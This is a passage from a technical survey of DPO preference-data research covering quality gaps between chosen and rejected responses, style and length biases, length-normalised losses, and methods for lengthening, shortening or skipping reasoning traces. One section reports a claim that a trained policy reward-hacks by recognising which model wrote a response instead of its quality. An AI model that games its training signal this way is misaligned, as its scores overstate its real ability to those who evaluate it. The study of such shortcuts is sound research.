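| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 45.8 on the same benchmarks, 11.4 points below the model trained on its responses. Training on the best small-model pair matched training on the expensive data. About a third of the average gain from that pair comes from AlpacaEval 2, where style can affect the score. But accuracy on MATH also rose, from 31.2% to 42.6%, which the 3B model's style alone is unlikely to explain.

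The size rule was a fairly good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on those labels gave an average of 62.9.

### Why two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner, which sorts points into two classes. A unit vector θ* describes the correct classifier. The student, the better teacher and the worse teacher have their own unit vectors, whose cosines with θ* are α<sub>0</sub>, α<sub>c</sub> and α<sub>r</sub>. A higher cosine means higher accuracy. On each point, training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers the probability of the worse teacher's label. Averaged over many points, these updates move the student's vector in the direction of the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's.

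Part of each vector points along θ*, and the rest is error. Subtracting the teachers' vectors leaves a useful component of size α<sub>c</sub> − α<sub>r</sub> and a difference between their errors. The student begins to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where e is the inner product of the student's error with the difference between the teachers' errors. It is positive when the better teacher's errors resemble the student's more than the worse teacher's do.

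Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. The cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the left side is 0.096 and the student improves if e is below 0.12. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and e is close to zero. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

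The words "randomly drawn" matter because two real language models may differ consistently in some habit that the student is already prone to. In that case, e could be large.

### Does the chosen response matter more?

Geng and colleagues tested how much the delta, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, matters by building 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. They had GPT-4o rate samples of the responses from 1 to 5 and trained the same 8-billion-parameter student on each dataset. The student's performance rose with the average delta up to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered when the model that wrote them was much weaker than the student, but beyond the student's own level, stronger models added little. SFT, by contrast, improved the student only when the responses came from a stronger model.

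Training on two datasets made the student worse. Both used the 72B model's responses as the chosen ones, with rejected responses from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. In both cases, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell. All three models were much stronger than the student, so training may have taught it to avoid good responses along with slightly less good ones.

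*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. Its experiments use chat data and measure quality with reward-model scores. In one design, the chosen response is always the best one for its prompt, and the rejected response varies from good to poor. In the other, the rejected response is always the worst one, and the chosen response varies from moderate to good.

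It also includes a theorem that DPO with fixed chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones approximates SFT on the chosen responses. The start of training gives some intuition for this, because DPO then moves the model along the average chosen gradient minus the average rejected one. If the rejected responses are random samples from the model itself, their average gradient is zero, since a model can't make all its own responses more likely at once. That leaves only the average chosen gradient, which is the direction SFT follows.

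This helps to reconcile the two papers. When the student writes the rejected responses, DPO starts out much like imitation, so the quality of the chosen responses should matter most. When a different, weaker model writes them, the gradient from the rejected responses doesn't cancel, and pushing away from that model can teach the student something. Geng and colleagues tested nearly the reverse of the theorem's case by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the score fell to 63.2, and with SFT on the model's own responses, it fell to 62.7. The gain is small, but the chosen responses were no better than what the student could already write.

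The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also change the delta, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, whenever they change either response. If only the delta mattered, improving the chosen response should help as much as worsening the rejected one. But if the delta is already so large that the gains have levelled off, worsening the rejected response further would have little effect even under the delta hypothesis.

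### Reversing the answer key

These studies mostly concern ordinary chat responses. Lee and colleagues asked the same question about models that write long reasoning traces. They trained Nemotron-8B, which already solved 91.2% of MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Training it to prefer traces from one weaker reasoning model, s1-7B, over traces from another, s1-3B, improved it about as much as training it to prefer correct traces over incorrect ones from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on the s1-7B traces made it worse.

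They then tested how much correctness itself contributes, using four datasets of traces that Nemotron-4B wrote for the same 3,500 maths problems. In each dataset, the chosen traces were either all correct or all incorrect, and the same was separately true of the rejected traces. The maths score averages seven benchmarks, and the STEM score covers TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Chosen over rejected | Maths | STEM |
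|---|---|---|
| No preference training | about 71.1% | about 56.7% |
| Correct over incorrect | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Correct over correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Incorrect over correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |
| Incorrect over incorrect | 71.9% | 57.09% |

Training on the usual pairs gave the highest maths scores, but even training on pairs that preferred wrong answers to right ones improved on the starting model. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gains but does not dominate them, and that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. On STEM questions, rejecting incorrect traces gave scores about half a point higher than rejecting correct ones. The team suggests that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer to other subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

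Both conclusions depend on gaps of about one point or less, and the paper reports no error bars or repeated training runs. A rough calculation shows how much the maths score could vary by chance. The seven benchmarks range from AIME exams with 30 problems each to GSM8K with 1,319. If every sampled answer were an independent draw at the model's average accuracy, the overall score would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The true figure is lower, because a model solves some problems every time and others never. If this halves the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points. Among four equally good models, the best would then typically beat the worst by between 1.1 and 1.5 points, and the observed gap was 1.1. The calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which would widen the expected gap.

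The STEM ranking is no more reliable. If the score is a plain average of the two benchmarks, different results on about ten of TheoremQA's 800 questions could account for the whole spread between the four datasets. The dataset in which both the chosen and rejected traces were incorrect came last in maths but second in STEM, as one might expect if the rankings were mostly noise.

The gains over the starting model, from 0.8 to 1.9 points, are somewhat more convincing because all four models improved. But the gains all rely on the same measurement of the starting model, so a score that was low by chance would inflate all four. Lee and colleagues also selected the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate the trained models' scores but not the starting model's.

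The explanation that process quality drives the gains has a further problem. When both traces are correct, the paper describes no rule for choosing between them. If the choice was arbitrary, neither the chosen nor the rejected traces have better reasoning on average, so the delta is zero. When an incorrect trace is chosen over a correct one, the chosen reasoning is probably worse on average. Gains in these cases could come from noise, checkpoint selection or a general effect of training on maths traces. Geng and colleagues saw no such general effect in their controls, where training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed little and reversing the quality labels hurt performance.

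The experiment still counts as evidence against the claim that reversed correctness labels must badly damage a reasoning model, but results from one student can't show how far this generalises. Nemotron-8B was already good at maths, and the learning rate was only 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the training may not have changed it much. A weaker student, or one trained harder, might depend much more on whether the preferred trace is correct.

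### Five judged qualities

Lee and colleagues also tried to identify what makes one trace better than another. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120b, scored each trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and they averaged five scores for each:

- Factuality, whether the trace uses the values and constraints in the problem.
- Strategy coherence, whether the overall plan suits the problem.
- Step coherence, whether each step follows from the one before.
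- Computational precision, whether the arithmetic and algebra are free of errors.
- Signal-to-noise, whether the trace avoids digressions, repetition and comments about itself.

Signal-to-noise is close to style, while computational precision is close to correctness. Step coherence comes closest to the soundness of the argument.

The rejected traces all came from s1-3B, and the chosen traces came from increasingly capable models. The table shows the average difference in score between the chosen and rejected traces.

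| Quality | s1-7B over s1-3B | s1-32B over s1-3B | Nemotron-49B over s1-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.06 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Strategy coherence | 0.92 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Step coherence | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Computational precision | 0.85 | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| Signal-to-noise | 0.53 | 1.21 | 1.34 |

When stronger models wrote the chosen traces, maths scores hardly improved, but STEM and code scores rose. Lee and colleagues argue that the wider quality gaps explain this. That may be right, but all five gaps widened together, and unmeasured differences, including those in vocabulary and format, presumably widened too, so the table can't separate their effects.

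In a more direct test, training used only the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in one quality, selected from 16,500 pairs in which an s1-32B trace was preferred to an s1-3B trace. With 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose by up to 2 points on the easier maths benchmarks and 2.32 on the harder ones. With 5,000, accuracy on the harder benchmarks was within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full set. Selecting pairs by step coherence worked most consistently.

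The saving in data seems useful, but the evidence for selecting pairs by step coherence in particular is weak. At 1,000 pairs, the sets selected for step coherence and strategy coherence overlapped by 87.1%, so the comparison between the two depends on a small minority of pairs. The paper also reports no results for a random selection of the same size. DPO had already improved the model with 3,500 problems in the correctness experiment, so 5,000 random pairs might have done nearly as well.

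### How a generator's habits predict the label

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference between the two models' writing also distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) calls these differences generator-dependent biases. They are a special case of the spurious features described earlier.

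Suppose a feature, such as a bulleted list, appears in a fraction p<sub>c</sub> of the chosen generator's responses and p<sub>r</sub> of the rejected generator's. A classifier sees only whether each response has the feature. It picks the response that has it, and guesses if both or neither do. If p<sub>c</sub> is the larger and the two models write independently, its accuracy is

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

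If p<sub>r</sub> is larger, the classifier picks the response without the feature, and the same formula holds with the absolute difference. With fractions of 0.9 and 0.2, only the chosen response has the feature in 72% of pairs. In another 26%, the two responses match and guessing is right half the time. The classifier is therefore right 85% of the time without using any information about quality.

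Collecting more pairs doesn't change this figure, and the problem remains even if the differences between the models cancel out across subjects. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its maths answers and 30% of its coding answers, and the other uses them in 30% and 80%, bullet points don't predict the label overall. But a policy can distinguish maths problems from coding tasks, and within each subject bullet points predict the label 75% of the time.

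To see how strong such differences are in practice, Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier 11 features of answers to GSM8K problems, including bold text, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not length. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, where 50% is chance. It was 83% for a pair of OLMo 2 models and 100% for another pair, which they included to show how extreme the problem can become.

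Length was a strong clue in some model pairs too. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's 81.66% of the time, and Gemma2-27B's was longer than Gemma2-9B's 86.96% of the time. But in one of the OLMo 2 pairs, the larger model's response was longer only 47.72% of the time, so balancing length would not have removed the stylistic clues.

### Single pairs against a judged pool

To measure the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from the preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model. Many models had written the original responses, and a judge model had ranked them. Curci and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from a single pair of models, always treating the larger model's response as the preferred one, and repeated this with five different pairs. Training on the original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training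 on data from a single pair changed it by −0.14 points on average, with results between −0.88 and +0.67.

The contrast was smaller for other students. The table shows changes in the average score across seven benchmarks. It also includes a third kind of dataset, which drew on nine generators and used no judge.

| Student | Single pairs, averaged | Nine generators, no judge | Original judged pool |
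|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the nine-generator data, Curci and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and always labeled the response from the higher tier as chosen. Middle-tier models therefore wrote both chosen and rejected responses, so their habits no longer predicted the label. Top-tier responses were still always chosen, however, and bottom-tier responses were always rejected. If a feature appears in 90% of top-tier responses and 20% of bottom-tier ones, it predicts the label in about 73% of pairs, compared with 85% if the data came from just two models with those rates. As this remaining correlation would suggest, the tiers only partly fixed the problem.

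Most of the improvement from using nine generators instead of single pairs came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, many of them about format. On the other six benchmarks taken together, two of the four students did slightly better with nine generators than with single pairs, and two did slightly worse.

Curci and colleagues attribute the weak results of single pairs to reward hacking. During training, the policy's implicit rewards ranked single-pair responses correctly about 27 percentage points more often than responses from the judged pool, yet training on single pairs improved benchmark scores less. This would be expected if the policy had learned to recognise the generators. But the two datasets shared only their prompts, and a pair such as Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B may also be easier to rank because its responses have a larger and more obvious difference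 in quality. They did not remove the stylistic features and retrain, so the causal link remains untested.

### How far the studies conflict

Studies disagree most sharply about OLMo 2. Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to those of the 1.5B model, which raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original judged data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1B version of OLMo 2 and found that no single pair of models came close to the judged data. The two studies used different generators, students and benchmarks. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, and they left out AlpacaEval 2, where the earlier gains were largest. A single pair can evidently match a judged pool, but preferring the larger model's responses doesn't ensure that it will. Olmo 3's developers have also used labels based on model size.

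The conflict with Lee and colleagues is weaker, because the pairs contain different kinds of text. Curci and colleagues generated their data with thinking disabled, so Qwen3 answered without first writing a long trace. The responses could include short working, but few would resemble the traces from s1 or Nemotron. The results on maths were also less one-sided than the overall averages. On MATH-500, the single pairs averaged slightly larger gains than the judged pool for three of the four students in the table above.

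The formula applies to text of any length. Long traces can contain many more habits that could reveal which model wrote them, such as how often it writes "wait" or restates the problem. They can also differ more in the quality of their arguments. Neither study measures which of these differences influences training more.

The objection affects the experiments by Lee and colleagues unevenly. In the correctness experiment, Nemotron-4B wrote both traces in every pair, so differences between generators could not reveal the label. Anything that tends to accompany right answers, such as brevity, still could. In the experiments on stronger generators and judged qualities, s1-3B wrote every rejected trace and none of the chosen ones, so a model could have lowered the loss just by learning to write less like s1-3B. Running the style-only classifier on those traces would show how easy that was. Repeating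 the selection by step coherence with one model writing both sides would show whether coherence still helps when the writer's identity can't reveal the label.

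## Experiments on longer, shorter and optional reasoning

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, since a program only has to count tokens. Researchers first noticed changes in length as a side effect of DPO. Later they built pairs to make reasoning longer or shorter, or to let the model skip it.

### How a small difference in length grows

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on two sets of human preferences. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the model's responses averaged about twice the length of those in the data. A smaller beta made them even longer.

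When the chosen response is longer, it continues past the point where the rejected one ends, so training makes the model less likely to stop at such points. A modest drop in the chance of stopping after each sentence, from 10% to 5%, doubles the average length from ten sentences to twenty. The loss contains no target length, just as it contained no target number of headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. Long responses also benefit because the loss adds up log-ratios over tokens. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 6 to the total for a 600-token response but only 2 for a 200-token one.

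Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the trained model's own responses. They interpret this as a bias that appears only on unfamiliar text. However, part of the correlation is mathematical, because when a policy scores its own samples, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher implicit reward under any trained policy.

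Judges' preference for long answers can hide the problem. In the dialogue runs, responses nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and GPT-4's ratings peaked at the same point. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares three sizes of Tülu 2, an older open model, before and after DPO, and answers grew by 39–45%. The 70-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on a version that adjusts for length, so most of the gain came from something other than length.

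DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs sampled from the model itself, and its answers became about 3% shorter.

### Three corrections to the loss

Park and colleagues go back to the RLHF objective and subtract a cost of α for every token in the response. The derivation then proceeds as before and adds a length term to the margin, m:

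$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With an α of 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a bonus of 1. The pair's gradient weight at the start of training is then 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the policy learns less from it. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The regularised dialogue model kept improving throughout training and ended up performing better than the ordinary one, with responses almost half as long.

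Length-normalised DPO divides each change in log-probability by the number of tokens:

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \beta\left[\frac{\Delta_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{\Delta_l}{|y_l|}\right]$$

This removes the advantage that long responses get from summing over more tokens. In the example of 600 and 200 tokens, where every token's log-probability rises by 0.01, ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.4, while the normalised margin is zero. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses this loss because a policy could otherwise separate the paper's 447 style pairs by length alone. But the labels may still favour longer responses, and the policy can learn from them not to stop.

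Dividing by length also changes the meaning of beta. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses a beta of 5, which is equivalent to a beta of about 0.017 (5/300) in ordinary DPO when both responses are 300 tokens long, and about 0.0017 when both are 3,000. A developer who switches losses without adjusting beta therefore changes how far the policy can move from the reference model.

SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, drops the reference model as well:

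$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO's reward is the average log-probability per token, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues wanted the training reward to match the measure that matters when the model generates text. In almost half of the pairs that DPO had learned to rank correctly, the chosen response still had the lower average log-probability. SimPO corrects that mismatch directly, but it drops the explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

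SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 across four setups. In one of them, Mistral 7B fine-tuned on chat data, the adjusted win rates were 15.1% for DPO, 21.5% for SimPO, 16.8% for SimPO with its target margin γ set to zero, and 11.9% for SimPO without length normalisation. Most of SimPO's advantage over DPO in that setup therefore depended on the target margin.

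The collapse without length normalisation shows how much SimPO needs it, but DPO may need it less. Without a reference model, a long response starts with a far lower total log-probability than a short one, and the policy has to inflate the probability of long text to rank it first. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so long responses don't start at this disadvantage.

Other tests of length normalisation have had mixed results. *Tulu 3* (2024) tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. In *TELLER* (2026), which trains a model to link table entries to the entities they name, restoring normalisation at one stage corrected 714 predictions but made 477 correct ones wrong. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding normalisation significantly hurt results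 on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and notes that it effectively lowers beta. The benefit may therefore depend on whether the developer retunes beta.

### Long traces chosen over short ones

Long reasoning traces can score better than short ones, and some developers have used DPO to encourage them. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, ThinkPO. The chosen traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and the rejected ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a smaller model that writes short solutions. The two traces reached the same answer in 8,080 pairs and different answers in another 2,000, so about 80% of the pairs differed in style but not in outcome.

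Yang and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 to train several models that had already gone through SFT on long traces. The table gives results for two of them. The Bespoke-Stratos-7B scores are averages over three sampling temperatures, which set how random the model's choice of tokens is, while the DeepSeek model's scores come from one temperature.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy | Its average tokens | Bespoke-Stratos-7B, accuracy |
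|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.4% → 91.2% | 2,577 → 3,021 | 78.5% → 79.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% → 43.3% | 11,419 → 12,875 | 16.7% → 18.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 47.0% → 49.5% | 4,895 → 5,604 | 35.5% → 38.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.2% → 87.6% | 619 → 668 | 91.5% → 92.2% |
| OlympiadBench maths | 58.6% → 58.6% | 7,196 → 7,383 | 39.7% → 44.3% |

The most quoted result is the rise on MATH500 from 87.4% to 91.2%, which is 19 more problems out of 500. The same model solved four fewer of the 30 AIME problems, and its plain average over the five benchmarks fell from 67.4% to 66.0%. Yang and colleagues point out that a few problems can swing an AIME score, but this applies to gains as well as losses. They report an 8.6% improvement in accuracy for a third model, but that figure averages relative changes, and most of it comes from AIME, where the model went from six correct answers to eight. The third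 model's plain average rose from 55.3% to 57.4%. The Bespoke-Stratos results are more persuasive because accuracy rose on all five benchmarks when averaged over temperatures.

Length might explain these gains, but so might the source of the traces, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote every chosen trace and a much weaker model wrote every rejected one. Experiments by Geng and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues showed that pairs built this way could raise scores even when nobody selected for length.

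One of ThinkPO's tests is evidence against length as the main cause. Yang and colleagues built three sets of 1,000 pairs, with average length differences of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens, and used each to train Bespoke-Stratos-7B. If length were responsible, the largest difference should have helped most, but the model trained on the smallest difference had the highest average accuracy, 58.2%, compared with 55.2% and 55.7% for the other two. Nearly all of that lead came from three or four AIME problems. Without AIME, the starting model averages 64.7% and the three trained models average between 65.5% and 66.0%, so a sevenfold increase in the length difference barely changed accuracy.

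This isn't conclusive, because problems whose traces differ greatly in length are probably harder or otherwise unlike the rest. A cleaner experiment would pair long and short traces from one model that reach the same answer, then train one copy of the student to prefer the long traces and another to prefer the short ones.

In one example from ThinkPO, the longer reasoning after DPO included both a useful check and needless repetition. The problem was to count the two-digit numbers that divide both 100 and 150, which are 10, 25 and 50. Before DPO, the model listed all the common factors but called 10 a single-digit number and answered two. After DPO, it also began with two, but then checked the candidates one by one and found the third. It went on to recheck the same three numbers several more times.

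*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite of ThinkPO. It reports that DPO tends to make small distilled models reason at length as a formality, and that trace length affected performance in DPO but not in SFT. It therefore proposes using the longest traces for SFT and the shortest for DPO. *SteadyThought* (2026) addresses under-thinking, in which a model abandons ideas before working them out. It applies a length-normalised preference loss inspired by SimPO to individual thoughts, so the training can favour a better-developed thought without favouring a longer trace.

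### Short traces chosen over long ones

Models trained to reason at length often continue after they have the answer, which takes extra time and computing power. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 (2025) introduced long-to-short DPO, an influential way to build pairs that discourage this. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the chosen trace is the shortest correct one, and the rejected trace is either a correct one at least 1.5 times as long or a longer one with a wrong answer.

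Pan and colleagues tested this rule on open models alongside their own method, ChainPrune. They argue that counting tokens can produce "pseudo-conciseness", where a trace has fewer words but more steps. In their example, one trace computes 147 + 264 + 189 + 200 in 242 tokens and 13 steps, while another takes 348 tokens but only 6 steps. The correct trace with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps in only 33.95% of their training problems.

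The step count depends on layout, though, because Pan and colleagues split traces at blank lines. A model can therefore lower the count by writing longer paragraphs. The six-step version of the sum has more repetition than the 13-step version, with two long paragraphs of rechecking that include a check of whether it has used all four numbers.

ChainPrune builds its pairs as follows:

1. The model writes 16 traces for each of 9,967 maths problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per trace.
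2. A program looks for steps with nearly the same meaning in different traces and joins the traces at those points, provided the join doesn't make the model less certain of the text. A path through the resulting tree can combine the start of one trace with the end of another.
3. Among the paths with correct answers, the program chooses one that is shortest in both tokens and steps. If there is none, it takes the path with the fewest tokens among those that no other path beats on both counts.
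4. The rejected trace is either a correct one with at least five more steps and 1.5 times the tokens, or a wrong one that is longer on both counts.

The third step always selects the path with the fewest tokens, as Kimi's rule does, because no other path can beat that one on both tokens and steps. Pan and colleagues also give a formula that combines the two lengths, √(tokens² + steps²), but steps hardly affect it. For 2,170 tokens and 62 steps, it gives 2,171. ChainPrune differs from the Kimi rule in its joined traces, its stricter test for rejected traces, and its loss, which adds a log-likelihood term for the chosen trace.

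The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each cell gives accuracy, then average tokens and average steps in correct answers. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4%; 3,709; 111 | 54.8%; 7,346; 253 | 31.3%; 3,961; 166 |
| SFT on Kimi-rule chosen traces | 90.8%; 1,891; 52 | 54.4%; 6,296; 199 | 33.4%; 3,494; 143 |
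| DPO on Kimi-rule pairs | 90.4%; 2,777; 124 | 51.3%; 6,144; 306 | 17.0%; 1,953; 57 |
| ChainPrune | 93.0%; 2,170; 62 | 58.3%; 5,688; 225 | 35.0%; 3,048; 116 |

ChainPrune reduced tokens by 28.1% and steps by 26.8% on average without lowering accuracy. On the two maths benchmarks, the Kimi rule with ordinary DPO reduced tokens but increased steps, which is the pattern Pan and colleagues warn about. They reproduced the rule on a small model, so these results don't show how it worked on Kimi k1.5 itself.

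SFT alone on the short traces halved the tokens on MATH500, a larger reduction than either preference method achieved, but accuracy fell by 1.6 points. When Pan and colleagues used the tenth-shortest correct trace as the chosen response instead of the shortest, the model averaged 2,427 tokens on MATH500, which kept over 80% of the reduction. On AIME 2024, it kept less than half.

Comparing the losses separates some of these effects. The table gives accuracy and average token counts. DAST is an earlier method that adjusts reasoning length to problem difficulty.

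| Pairs | Loss | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi rule | DPO | 90.4%; 2,777 | 51.3%; 6,144 |
| Kimi rule | DPO plus log-likelihood term | 92.8%; 2,373 | 55.8%; 6,077 |
| DAST | SimPO | 91.8%; 3,264 | 53.8%; 6,909 |
| DAST | DPO plus log-likelihood term | 92.8%; 2,572 | 58.3%; 6,188 |
| ChainPrune | DPO plus log-likelihood term | 93.0%; 2,170 | 58.3%; 5,688 |

The added term helped on both earlier sets of pairs. Pan and colleagues never ran DPO and SimPO on the same pairs, so the table doesn't show which of the two works better. They also tracked 1,000 pairs during training and found that the chosen trace became more likely while the rejected one became less likely in only 3.4% of pairs under DPO and 14.4% under SimPO. They attribute these low rates to gradient entanglement.

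On the Kimi-rule pairs, the added term gave both shorter traces and higher accuracy, so shorter traces alone can't explain why ordinary DPO lowered accuracy on maths. With the same loss function, ChainPrune's pairs gave nearly the same accuracy as the other two sets, so the main benefit of its elaborate selection was a further 6% to 16% reduction in tokens.

Pan and colleagues also had three judge models classify the steps in MATH500 traces. ChainPrune reduced faulty steps from 102 to 43, useless reflections from 124 to 47 and redundant steps from 132 to 45. Since its traces had about half as many steps overall, cutting steps at random would also have roughly halved all three counts. Relative to the number of steps, faulty ones fell by about 15%, useless reflections by 23% and redundant steps by 31%. This suggests that training removed repetition somewhat more often than other steps, though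 the effect is smaller than the drop in raw counts.

### Skipping the reasoning

For some problems, the model doesn't need a written trace. In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to decide whether to reason before writing a database query.

For each of the 9,428 training questions, the model wrote 16 answers with reasoning and 16 without. If all 16 direct answers were correct, the SFT example showed a direct answer. Otherwise it showed a correct answer with reasoning, if there was one. After SFT, the model generated a new set of answers, and Jang and colleagues built the DPO pairs from these rules:

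- If all 16 direct answers succeed, a direct answer is chosen. The rejected one is a wrong answer with reasoning or, if those all succeed too, a correct one.
- In other cases, the mode with more successes supplies a correct chosen answer and the other mode supplies a wrong rejected one.
- If the two modes have the same number of successes, between 1 and 15, both answers come from one mode picked at random, with the correct one chosen.
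- If every answer in both modes is wrong, the question is left out.

When all 32 answers are correct, both responses in the pair are correct, so the preference is only for leaving out the reasoning. In the other pairs, the preference reflects both whether a response includes reasoning and whether it is correct.

The table gives the share of queries that returned the right result on Spider and BIRD, two text-to-SQL benchmarks. The first figure is for a single answer generated by always picking the most probable token, and the second is for a majority vote among eight sampled answers.

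| Training | Spider | BIRD | Average tokens (Spider, BIRD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, always reason | 84.6%, 87.1% | 56.9%, 59.8% | 236, 321 |
| SFT, optional reasoning | 85.3%, 86.7% | 57.2%, 60.2% | 187, 275 |
| SFT and DPO, never reason | 84.2%, 84.5% | 57.6%, 58.0% | 33, 55 |
| SFT and DPO, always reason | 69.1%, 83.3% | 54.0%, 59.6% | 234, 325 |
| SFT and DPO, optional reasoning | 86.2%, 86.8% | 58.2%, 60.3% | 176, 265 |

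Compared with the DPO model that always reasons, optional reasoning used 24.6% fewer tokens on Spider and 18.3% fewer on BIRD, and reduced average waiting time by 17.1% and 11.5%, respectively. The DPO model is a weak baseline for accuracy, since DPO lowered its single-answer score on Spider by 15 points. Compared with the SFT model that always reasons, the optional model scored 1.6 points higher on Spider with single answers and 0.3 points lower with voting.

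SFT produced most of the token savings. DPO reduced tokens by only a further 6% on Spider and 4% on BIRD, while raising single-answer accuracy by about one point on each. On BIRD, the model that never reasons came within 0.6 points of the model with optional reasoning on single answers, while using about a fifth of the tokens. Reasoning helped more with voting, where the model with optional reasoning led by 2.3 points.

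The trained model reasoned more often as questions got harder across Spider's four difficulty levels. The untrained model showed the same trend when Jang and colleagues gave it the same prompt, but it reasoned much less often. Training therefore didn't create the link with difficulty, though it may have set a better threshold for when to reason.

### When a shorter trace is enough

ChainPrune cut tokens by 41% on MATH500 but by only about 22% on the harder AIME problems, without lowering accuracy on either. Pan and colleagues found that the shortest correct trace is longer for harder problems, so a rule that prefers this trace will automatically allow more reasoning on them. On easy problems, the model has often finished the calculation long before it stops, so most of the removed text is probably repetition.

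On hard problems, the shortest correct trace may come from an unreliable shortcut that happened to work. Suppose a shortcut leads to the right answer one time in five. If the model tries it 16 times, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The selection rule will then prefer the shortcut to a slower method that nearly always works. The answer checker can't detect this because it checks whether a trace's answer is correct, not how often the method fails. A length limit worsens the problem by discarding long solutions before selection begins. During sampling, ChainPrune limited traces to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of what the model could use in the tests.

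The LiveCodeBench results may show a model losing reasoning it needed. After DPO on Kimi-rule pairs, average tokens fell by half and accuracy dropped from 31.3% to 17.0%. All the training problems were in maths, so the pairs didn't test whether brief reasoning was enough for programming. But the token average covers only correct answers, so it also falls when a model solves fewer hard problems. Ordinary DPO had also damaged accuracy on maths for reasons other than brevity, and Pan and colleagues didn't report a LiveCodeBench score for a model trained on the same pairs with the added term.

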